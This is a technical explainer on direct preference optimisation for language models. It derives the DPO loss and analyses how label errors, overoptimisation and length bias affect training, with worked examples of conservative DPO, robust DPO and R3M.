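# Preference optimisation without a reward model under label errors, overoptimisation and length bias

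## How can a language model be trained on preferences without a reward model?

Preference optimisation is a late stage in the training of large language models. By then, the model has learnt to predict text from a huge body of writing, and developers have usually fine-tuned it on examples of good answers. Preference optimisation adds information that neither step uses, namely which of two passable answers people like better. It trains the model on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses. The response that an annotator marked as better is called the winner, and the other is called the loser. A large part of the method's appeal is that picking the better of two answers is often easier than writing an excellent one.

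Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the established way to train on preference pairs, uses a reward model to score responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that removes the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs with a classification loss. The derivation is short and consists mostly of rewriting the RLHF objective.

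### The two-stage route

In this literature, a language model is a *policy* $\pi$, a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). This product is quick to compute for one response, but a sum over all possible responses is infeasible because there are far too many of them.

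RLHF needs a link between comparisons and scores, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Suppose every response has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, a number that nobody observes. The chance that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

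The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two responses' rewards into the probability that a label favours the response with the higher reward. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing, because only the gap matters. The model also allows for honest disagreement, since at a gap of 1 about 27% of labels favour the response with the lower reward.

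In the first stage, developers fit a reward model $r_\phi$, typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. They choose its parameters to minimise the average of $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. This maximises the probability of the observed labels under the model.

In the second stage they train the policy to score well on the reward model without straying too far from a fixed starting point, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

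$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\,[r_\phi(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the trained policy, of the log of the ratio of a response's probability under that policy to its probability under the reference policy. (All logs here are natural logs.) It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. If the reference policy splits its probability evenly between two responses and the trained policy splits it 90 to 10, the KL divergence is about 0.37.

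The penalty is included because the reward model is reliable only on responses like those it was trained on, and because the policy may otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, it approaches the reference policy.

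Developers usually run this second stage with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO takes a lot of computation because the policy has to generate new responses throughout training and the reward model has to score them. It also has many settings that need tuning.

### Removing the reward model

DPO starts from the second-stage objective and solves it on paper. Fix a prompt and a reward $r$. The policy should maximise the average of $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over its own responses. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimisation, and because $r/\beta$ equals $\log\exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

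$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right].$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big/\, Z(x).$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The term $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The optimal policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales the results to sum to one.

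As a recipe for training this is useless, since $Z(x)$ is exactly the kind of sum over all responses that nobody can compute. The trick is to run the formula backwards. Taking logs and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward normalising term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so when this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, the term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. What remains is a formula for the chance of a preference that contains only the optimal policy and the reference policy. Put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the unknown optimal one, ask for the parameters that make the observed labels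 most probable, and the result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\rho_\theta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ is the log-ratio of a response $y$ to the prompt $x$. The formula is the reward model's loss with the reward replaced by $\beta\rho_\theta(y)$, which is the *implicit reward* of the response. The *margin* is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's.

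In theory, a reward of this form can replace any reward function without changing the preference probabilities or the optimal policy. Both stay the same when two reward functions differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every group of reward functions that differ only in this way contains exactly one that can be written as a log-ratio, provided that $\beta$ is positive and the reference policy gives every response some probability.

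Training follows the gradient of the loss, which is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\text{margin})\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Each step raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. The factor $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, called the *gradient weight*, is the probability of the opposite label under the current policy's implicit rewards. A pair therefore gets a small weight if the policy already orders it correctly by a wide margin, and a large weight if the policy orders it wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weight, the language model could degenerate.

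### One pair in numbers

If the log-ratio is +2 for the winner of a pair and −8 for the loser, the trained policy makes the winner about 7 times as probable as the reference policy does, and the loser about 3,000 times less probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.8, so the margin is 1. If the annotator had swapped the labels, the same policy would have a margin of −1.

| Situation | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
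|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training (policy equals reference) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Label as given | 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| Label reversed | −1 | 1.313 | 0.731 |

For this policy, a reversed label has nearly three times the gradient weight of the original label, which is not a defect in itself. Suppose the true reward gap is also 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 73.1% of annotators label the pair as given, and each of their labels has weight 0.269. The other 26.9% reverse it, and each of their labels has weight 0.731. The two contributions cancel exactly, so the margin stays at its true value.

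At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy can move far from the reference policy. In the example, a reward gap of 1 corresponds to a gap of 10 between the log-ratios, so the optimal policy shifts the odds between the two responses by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

### Three faults

Preference labels can be wrong because annotators get tired, lack expertise or misread the context, and some may falsify labels on purpose. The pulls in the example balance only if labels are reversed as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Errors add more reversals, and each one gets a large weight when the policy ranks the pair correctly. The simplest way to model these errors is with a *flip rate*, a fixed probability that a label has been reversed.

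Overoptimisation occurs when further training improves the training objective but lowers true response quality. In RLHF this happens when the policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −5 for the winner and −15 for the loser give the same margin of 1 as +2 and −8, but they mean that the policy makes the winner about 150 times less probable than the reference policy does. The lost probability goes to other responses, possibly ones that no annotator compared. Rafailov and colleagues already wondered whether overoptimisation caused a slight late decline in their own results.

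Models trained on preferences, with or without a reward model, tend to show length bias, giving longer answers than quality warrants. They easily learn to favour length from preference data, where a long answer can win comparisons even if it is padded or repetitive.

The main alternative that keeps reward models is a *reward ensemble*, a set of reward models trained on the same task. Developers combine their scores, usually cautiously.

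### Offline and online training

The DPO described so far is *offline*, which means it trains on a fixed set of pairs. In *online* training, the current policy generates new responses throughout training, and a source of labels compares them. For example, the online method in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy in each round, and a judge such as OpenAI's GPT-4 picks the better one. Online training costs more, but its data cover the responses that the policy has come to favour. Standard RLHF is in between, because its policy generates new responses during training but its reward model is usually trained on a fixed set of labels.

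Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, say that DPO is not strictly a maximum-likelihood estimate of the optimal policy, because the pairs come from the starting model rather than from that policy. This may be too severe, since the likelihood of a label *given* its pair is valid wherever the pair came from. But pairs from the starting model carry little information about responses that model rarely gives.

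### How researchers measure success

The most common measure is the *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to an opponent's. Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones, using GPT-4 as the judge, and report win rates of about 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO. These rates depend on the judge. When the two methods were compared directly, human raters preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when its prompt included a request for concision and only 47% without one, so the prompt's wording changed which method won. Without that request, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The human raters agreed with one another on only 65% of these comparisons.

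A judge that prefers longer responses will overrate any method that lengthens them. The *length-controlled win rate*, which Dubois and colleagues proposed in 2024, adjusts for this statistically. Roughly speaking, it estimates how often the model would win if its responses were as long as the opponent's. Chen and colleagues measured rates of 4.92% for a model with seven billion parameters before preference training and 6.29% after ordinary DPO, both against a version of GPT-4. The absolute level depends heavily on the opponent, so the difference between the two rates is more informative than their low values.

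*Gold-reward experiments* replace human judgement with a large scoring model, called the gold model, whose scores are treated as the truth. Researchers use it to label the pairs, train a policy on those labels, and then score the policy with the same model. They can therefore measure true quality at every step and see if it falls while the training objective improves. The setup is less realistic than one with human judges, because the gold model is only a substitute for them.

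The original DPO paper includes a small experiment in which models continued film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, formed all six pairs, and used the classifier to label the better one in each pair. They then measured the true reward and the KL divergence from the reference policy across 22 training runs with different methods and settings. DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL, beating even a PPO run that received the classifier's scores directly. The test was easy, with a small model, a simple reward and noise-free labels. The result is still striking because PPO and DPO are supposed to optimise the same objective.

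### When the two routes share an answer

The two routes share an optimum if both use the Bradley-Terry likelihood on the same comparisons with the same $\beta$, the reference policy gives every response some probability, and the networks are flexible enough. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove that the two routes reach equally good policies when the reward model can represent the true reward, the policy network can represent the optimal policy, and both have unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

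*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the two solutions coincide even when annotators have different underlying tastes, as long as the regularisation strengths match. The Bradley-Terry model has to be true only for the further claim that the shared solution is the best policy under the true reward.

Flexibility is the condition most likely to fail. The derivation of $\pi^*$ allows any distribution over responses, but a real network, however large, can represent only a small fraction of them. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example in which this makes DPO lower the average true reward, even with infinite, clean data. There are three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 1, 2 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/3. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives them probabilities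 proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Nearly all the comparisons in the data are between A and C. Since A beats C, DPO raises $\theta$, which also makes B, the best response, less likely. With $\beta = 10$, the average true reward drops from 1 to about 0.97. A two-stage learner with an accurate reward model would lower $\theta$ instead and reach about 1.02.

Shi and colleagues show that DPO does at least as well as RLHF when the policy network can represent the optimal policy but the reward model is too weak to represent the true reward. This case is plausible because reward models are sometimes much smaller than the policies they train.

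Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a more contested claim in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They argue that the equivalence also requires a decent reference policy, and that the two methods pursue different objectives if the reference policy favours the loser by too much relative to the reward gap divided by $\beta$. This contradicts the proof by Shi and colleagues, which has no such condition and looks right. With a bad enough reference policy, the optimum of the RLHF objective itself gives the loser more probability than the winner, as Yang and colleagues accept, and DPO's exact optimum is that same policy. Their argument that DPO instead keeps increasing the margin seems to assume that a given pair always receives the same label. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the label can vary, and the conflicting labels stop the margin at the true reward gap. However, most real datasets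 label each pair only once, so the concern is partly justified for them.

The equivalence between DPO and training with a reward model concerns exact optima, which no training run on finite data reaches. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ samples, DPO's estimation error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward learner that exploits the sparsity gets down to roughly $k\log d/n$, which is far smaller when few features matter. The policy and reward networks are both flexible enough in this task that the two methods would agree given unlimited data. It is unclear how much of the advantage carries over to practice, because it depends on a reward learner built to look for sparse rewards, and the standard reward-model loss has no term that favours sparsity.

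## What do wrong labels do to DPO, and can a known error rate be corrected for?

The results so far assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Real datasets contain mistakes on top of the disagreement the model allows for.

### How often are labels wrong?

Label errors are hard to measure because nobody has the true preferences to check labels against, so researchers usually measure how often two people agree on the same items instead. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), early work on RLHF found that paid labellers matched the researchers' choice among four responses only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. The researchers matched one another about 60% of the time. A later project that kept in close contact with its labellers reached 77% agreement. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites 73% agreement between annotators on general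 instructions.

Disagreement overstates the error rate, though. Suppose every pair has a right answer and two annotators each miss it on 16% of pairs, independently. They will disagree on about 27% of pairs, because either one can be wrong while the other is right. So 73% agreement fits an error rate of around 16%, assuming all the disagreement comes from errors.

Annotators often disagree for reasons other than error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found conflicting preferences on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. They checked samples of these conflicts by hand and traced most of them to taste or unclear prompts. Response length played a part in about 40% of cases, while factual errors and broken outputs played a part in 14% in one dataset and 24% in the other. Annotators also disagree about whether two responses are equally good. In a test that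 *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes, trained experts and members of the public judged 209 pairs, with the option to call a pair equal. The two groups reached opposite verdicts on only 4.5% of pairs, but on about a quarter of all pairs one group saw a tie and the other did not.

Individual annotators are not very consistent either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked at cases where one person had rated two similar prompts. The typical annotator's scores differed by 15 points or more in over half of these cases in the PRISM dataset, and in about a third in the PluriHarms dataset. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since similar prompts can deserve different scores.

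*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collected published estimates and put the share of wrong labels at 20% to 40%, counting a label as wrong if it conflicts with a ground truth such as experts' preferences. Estimates for a single dataset can differ a lot. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on the human labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants, and the model scored the rejected response higher in 25% of the pairs. Reversing the labels on those pairs improved DPO's results, so most of those labels were probably wrong.

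Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, instead used Cleanlab, a tool that flags suspicious labels. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF, 48% of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The 48% is hard to believe as an error rate because it would make the Stanford labels little better than random, yet a reward model in the table that Gao and colleagues compiled agrees with about 74% of them.

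### What random flips do to the margin

Let $\varepsilon$ be the flip rate, the same for every pair. It has to be below one half, because at one half the labels carry no information, and above it they are wrong more often than right.

Let $m$ be the margin of a pair under its correct label. The pair's gradient weight is $\sigma(-m)$ with the correct label and $\sigma(m)$ with the reversed one, which is $e^m$ times as large. This factor is about 2.7 at the running example's margin of 1 and about 20 at a margin of 3.

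With a true reward gap of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the share of recorded labels that favour the better response drops from 73.1% to $0.8 \times 73.1\% + 0.2 \times 26.9\% = 63.9\%$. Given unlimited labels for the pair, DPO settles where $\sigma(m)$ equals this share, at a margin of 0.57 instead of 1. A true gap of 3 shrinks to 1.22, and the margin cannot exceed $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386$ however large the true gap is. The responses stay in the right order, but the policy learns a much weaker preference. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a true gap of 1, it shifts the odds by a factor of about 300 rather than 22,000.

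Wrong labels can do more harm when each pair has only one label, because a flexible network can then memorise a flipped label and keep widening the margin in favour of the worse response.

Gao and colleagues used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model on summaries and dialogues, with labels from an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model and errors added on purpose. Below an error rate of 30%, adding 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even at 45%, the DPO-trained model still beat the starting model more than half the time. Raising $\beta$ to compensate for the errors generally did not help.

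### Conservative DPO

If the flip rate is known, the likelihood can include it. The policy's prediction for a recorded label is then $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\sigma(-m)$, with $m$ now the margin computed from the recorded label, and the exact loss is minus the log of this. Moving the log inside the average gives a simpler loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m).$$

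This loss is never smaller than the exact loss, because the log is concave (Jensen's inequality). Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed it in 2023 as *conservative DPO*, or cDPO. It is a form of label smoothing, a common technique for training classifiers on softened labels. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, each label counts as 80% for the recorded winner and 20% for the other response.

On a pair with a single label, the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The derivative of the cDPO loss is $\sigma(m) - (1-\varepsilon)$, which is zero when

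$$m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the margin is 1.386, and the gradient pulls any larger margin back towards it. This limits memorisation only loosely, because with $\beta = 0.1$ a margin of 1.386 still lets the policy shift the odds between two responses by a factor of about a million.

cDPO can't undo the flips. It smooths labels that already contain them, which on average has the same effect as flipping labels a second time. If the flip rate and the smoothing rate are both 20%, the combined effect is the same as reversing 32% of the labels. With unlimited labels, a true gap of 1 then gives a margin of 0.34, further from the truth than ordinary DPO's 0.57.

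The exact loss does better in this respect, since with unlimited labels its minimum is at the true margin. Chowdhury and colleagues reject it because its average over the flips differs from the clean DPO loss. That seems a weak reason, but the exact loss is also non-convex, which makes it harder to optimise and analyse.

### Robust DPO

Robust DPO (rDPO), the method that Chowdhury and colleagues propose, starts from the requirement that the average loss over random flips should equal the loss on the clean label. Let $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ be the DPO loss. Take a pair with margin $m$ under its correct label, and let $A$ be the corrected loss if the label is intact and $B$ the corrected loss if it is flipped. The requirement has to hold for this pair and also for one whose correct label is the other way round, so there are two equations:

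$$(1-\varepsilon)A + \varepsilon B = \ell(m), \qquad \varepsilon A + (1-\varepsilon)B = \ell(-m).$$

Solving them gives

$$A = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

and $B$ is the same expression with $m$ and $-m$ swapped. Training therefore needs only one formula, applied to whichever label is in the data.

In the running example, $\ell(1) = 0.313$ and $\ell(-1) = 1.313$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the corrected loss is $(0.8 \times 0.313 - 0.2 \times 1.313)/0.6 = -0.020$ if the label is correct and $1.647$ if it is flipped. The average is $0.8 \times (-0.020) + 0.2 \times 1.647 = 0.313$, which equals the clean loss.

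The same correction appears in the gradients, where rDPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to DPO's weight and cDPO subtracts $\varepsilon$ from it. The table gives the weights at a margin of 1, for a pair whose correct label always favours the same response. With 20% of labels flipped, the net pull towards that response is 0.8 times the weight of an intact label minus 0.2 times the weight of a flipped one.

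| Loss | Weight if intact | Weight if flipped | Flipped ÷ intact | Net pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.269 | 0.731 | 2.7 | 0.069 |
| cDPO | 0.069 | 0.531 | 7.7 | −0.051 |
| rDPO | 0.602 | 1.064 | 1.8 | 0.269 |

rDPO's net pull is 0.269, exactly what DPO's would be on clean labels. rDPO pulls harder than DPO on both correct and flipped labels, but correct labels are more common, so the larger weights help on balance. cDPO's net pull is negative because it is pulling the margin back below 1.

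### The price of the correction

Since $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, the corrected loss simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

This is the DPO loss minus a bonus proportional to the margin. On a pair with a single label, the DPO loss tends to zero as the margin grows while the bonus keeps increasing, so the full loss has no lower bound. Its gradient weight tends to $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is a third at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, whereas DPO's tends to zero. If the label is wrong, the policy therefore keeps moving in the wrong direction unless something else stops it, such as contrary labels on similar pairs or early stopping.

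The correction also makes the loss noisier. At a margin of 1, the variance formula in the rDPO paper gives the corrected loss a standard deviation of 0.67 when $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and 2.4 when $\varepsilon = 0.4$. The average is 0.313 in both cases.

### What the guarantee covers

Chowdhury and colleagues prove their main result for *log-linear* policies, in which a response's probability is proportional to $\exp(\theta\cdot\phi(x,y))$. The features $\phi$ are fixed and training changes only the $d$ numbers in $\theta$, roughly like training only the last layer of a network. The proof assumes that clean labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the flip rate is known and that the features and parameters are bounded. The bound on the parameters rules out the runaway margins just described. The proof also requires the starting model's responses to vary in every direction of the feature space,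 a condition called feature coverage.

With $n$ pairs, the error in the parameters is then at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\beta(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the margins that the policy class allows. Flips multiply the error by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so matching the accuracy of clean data takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. The bound is better as a guide to scaling than as a prediction, since $1/\gamma$ is already about 22,000 if margins can reach 10.

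The abstract of the rDPO paper gives the same $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate for the suboptimality gap, which is the true value of the best policy minus that of the learned one. But Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, attribute to the paper only an $n^{-1/4}$ rate in general. Halving the gap takes four times as many pairs at the faster rate and sixteen times as many at the slower one.

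The rDPO paper gives both rates, under different conditions on a constant $\lambda$. The proof measures parameter error along the directions in which the paired responses differ, using the sample covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ of their feature differences. Some directions may hardly appear in the sample, so the proof replaces $\hat\Sigma$ with $\hat\Sigma + \lambda I$, which adds a term proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda}$ to the error. If $\hat\Sigma$ is invertible, $\lambda$ can be zero and the suboptimality gap shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. Otherwise, the theorem that converts parameter error into a suboptimality gap requires $\lambda$ to be at least of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. The added term is then of order $(d/n)^{1/4}$ and dominates the bound.

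Zhou and colleagues obtain the $n^{-1/2}$ rate without requiring $\hat\Sigma$ to be invertible, because their conversion works with padding $\lambda$ of order $d/n$, up to a log factor. The conversion only needs the padded sample matrix to match the true one up to a constant factor, which takes far less padding than the order $\sqrt{d/n}$ that is enough to cover the whole sampling error in the matrix. Their result applies to the rDPO policy itself, so they improve the proof without changing the algorithm.

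The rDPO loss came from privacy research. In randomised response, a survey technique from 1965, people reverse a yes-or-no answer with a known probability so that no single response reveals their true answer. Labels flipped at random with a known probability are mathematically the same, and shifting and rescaling them corrects the flips on average. At a flip rate of 20%, a recorded 1 becomes 1.333 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.333, so a true 1 averages $0.8 \times 1.333 - 0.2 \times 0.333 = 1$. Using these rescaled labels in logistic regression gives the rDPO loss.

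The bound still needs *all-policy coverage*, meaning that the data must represent the responses of every policy in the class. RLHF needs only coverage of one good policy if it uses low estimates for uncertain rewards, but DPO has no measure of uncertainty with which to do this. If the label errors are not random, and an adversary can inspect the data and choose the labels of a fraction $\alpha$ of the pairs, the bound also gains a term of order $\sqrt{\alpha}$ that does not shrink with more data.

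### Can ordinary DPO cope?

Ordinary DPO may need no correction if the only goal is to rank responses correctly. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) study how often a trained policy gives a new pair a margin with the wrong sign. They cover DPO, which uses a logistic loss, and the related methods IPO (squared loss) and SLiC (hinge loss). They analyse the policy after a limited number of training steps, as in real fine-tuning, instead of assuming that the loss has reached its minimum.

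In their model, the answer is one of two tokens, and the prompts that call for each answer form a cluster in the network's feature space. When the clusters are tight and far apart, the error on new pairs stays close to zero until the flip rate comes within roughly $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ of one half. Looser clusters need many more pairs. The number needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, the same factor as in the rDPO bound. At a flip rate of one half, accuracy is 50% for any data.

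Im and Li tested this on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with statements that express or reject a given trait. The model stayed accurate at higher flip rates when a trait's two clusters were far apart (willingness to make acausal trades) than when they were closer together (desire to remove safety precautions). The instruction-tuned version separated the clusters more and was more robust to flips, while a smaller model did worse on both. For poorly separated data, Im and Li recommend a loss designed for noise, such as Dr. DPO, which its developers tested at flip rates from 0 to 40%.

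These tasks are easier than judging two long answers. The measure also leaves out the size of the margin, which random flips shrink well before they reverse its sign.

### How rDPO performed in experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on a film-review task close to the one in the original DPO paper, using GPT-2 Large and reviews from the IMDb website. They kept only pairs with a reward gap above 0.1, which left 10,000 for training, and then flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, the average rewards were:

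| Training method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.99 |
| rDPO | 0.99 |
| SLiC | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |

DPO had dropped as low as 0.72 during training, while rDPO scored 0.99 at every checkpoint. The same correction helped PPO, which uses a separate reward model. PPO scored 0.78 with an ordinary reward model trained on the flipped labels, 0.87 with a label-smoothed one and 0.94 with a corrected one. So smoothing helped PPO even though it hurt DPO.

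The result is strong, but the test conditions are unusually favourable to rDPO. The label flips exactly match its assumed error model, and the reward is so easy to maximise that DPO on clean labels reached 0.99 within 200 steps. Training also made fewer than two passes through the data, so the unbounded loss had little chance to do damage.

The second test used the HH-RLHF dialogues with their original labels. The flip rate in those labels is unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and kept 0.1, which worked best. They then had another language model compare each trained model's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset, and reported the improvement in win rate over the starting model. For GPT-2 Large the improvement was 24.3% with rDPO, 22.2% with DPO and 18.3% with cDPO. For Llama-2-7B, with GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 51.2%, 45.8% and 39.2%.

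The order is the same for both models, but the gains over DPO are modest and are reported without error bars. rDPO also had an advantage because its flip rate was tuned on part of the test set, and DPO has no flip rate to tune. The chosen rate of 0.1 is well below the 25% to 39% of labels in the same dataset that automated checks flag as suspicious. A plausible reason is that many of those labels compare responses of similar quality, which the Bradley-Terry model already allows for, so the flip rate that works best in training need not match the share of labels that look wrong.

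## What can be done when the error rate is unknown or the errors are not random?

Conservative DPO and rDPO both need a flip rate and apply the same rate to every pair. Real errors are unlikely to be so uniform. Annotators make more mistakes on some prompts than on others, one careless annotator can mislabel thousands of pairs, and someone who wants to distort a model will choose which labels to falsify.

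Most alternatives assess a label by how well it fits the policy. If the policy ranks the rejected response well above the chosen one, the label may be wrong. This evidence is partly circular, because the policy learnt its ranking from the same labels. It is also unavailable at the start of training, when every margin is zero. It works best when errors are rare enough for correct labels on similar pairs to outweigh them.

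### Capping the pull of one pair

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give every pair its own noise term $\delta_i$, which they add to the reward gap inside the Bradley-Terry formula. A large noise term can account for a label that contradicts the rewards. They assume that most labels need no such correction, so their method, R3M, penalises each term by $\lambda$ times its absolute value. They developed it for reward models, then extended it to DPO, where the margin replaces the reward gap.

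For a pair with margin $m$ under its recorded label, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(m+\delta) + \lambda|\delta|.$$

As $\delta$ rises from zero, the first part falls at the rate $\sigma(-(m+\delta))$ and the penalty rises at the rate $\lambda$. If $\sigma(-m)$ is at most $\lambda$, a noise term isn't worth its price and $\delta$ stays at zero. Otherwise $\delta$ grows until the two rates are equal, which gives

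$$\delta = \max\Big\{0,\; \log\tfrac{1-\lambda}{\lambda} - m\Big\}, \qquad \text{gradient weight} = \min\{\sigma(-m),\, \lambda\}.$$

So the noise term is equivalent to capping the gradient weight at $\lambda$. It takes one line of code and adds almost no computation to training.

With $\lambda = 0.7$, the cap applies only to margins below −0.847, where the policy ranks the pair against its label by a fair amount. In the running example, the reversed label's weight drops from 0.731 to 0.7, and the correct label keeps its weight of 0.269. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the cap applies to margins below 2.197, so the correct and reversed labels both get a weight of 0.1, as does every pair at the start of training.

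As a side effect, a low cap removes most of the pull from opposing labels that stops DPO at the true reward gap. Given unlimited clean labels for a pair with a true gap of 1, R3M with $\lambda = 0.1$ settles at a margin of 3.27. With $\lambda = 0.7$ it settles at 1.06, but it then does little about random flips. At a flip rate of 20% it settles at 0.57, the same margin as DPO.

For R3M, Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error of the learned rewards is at most of order $(s + k)/n$, where $s$ is the number of corrupted labels, $k$ the number of rewards to estimate and $n$ the number of pairs. The corrupted labels can be arbitrary, which is an advantage over a model of random flips. But this guarantee is limited, because the bound shrinks only if $s$ grows more slowly than $n$, which is not the case at a constant error rate such as 20%.

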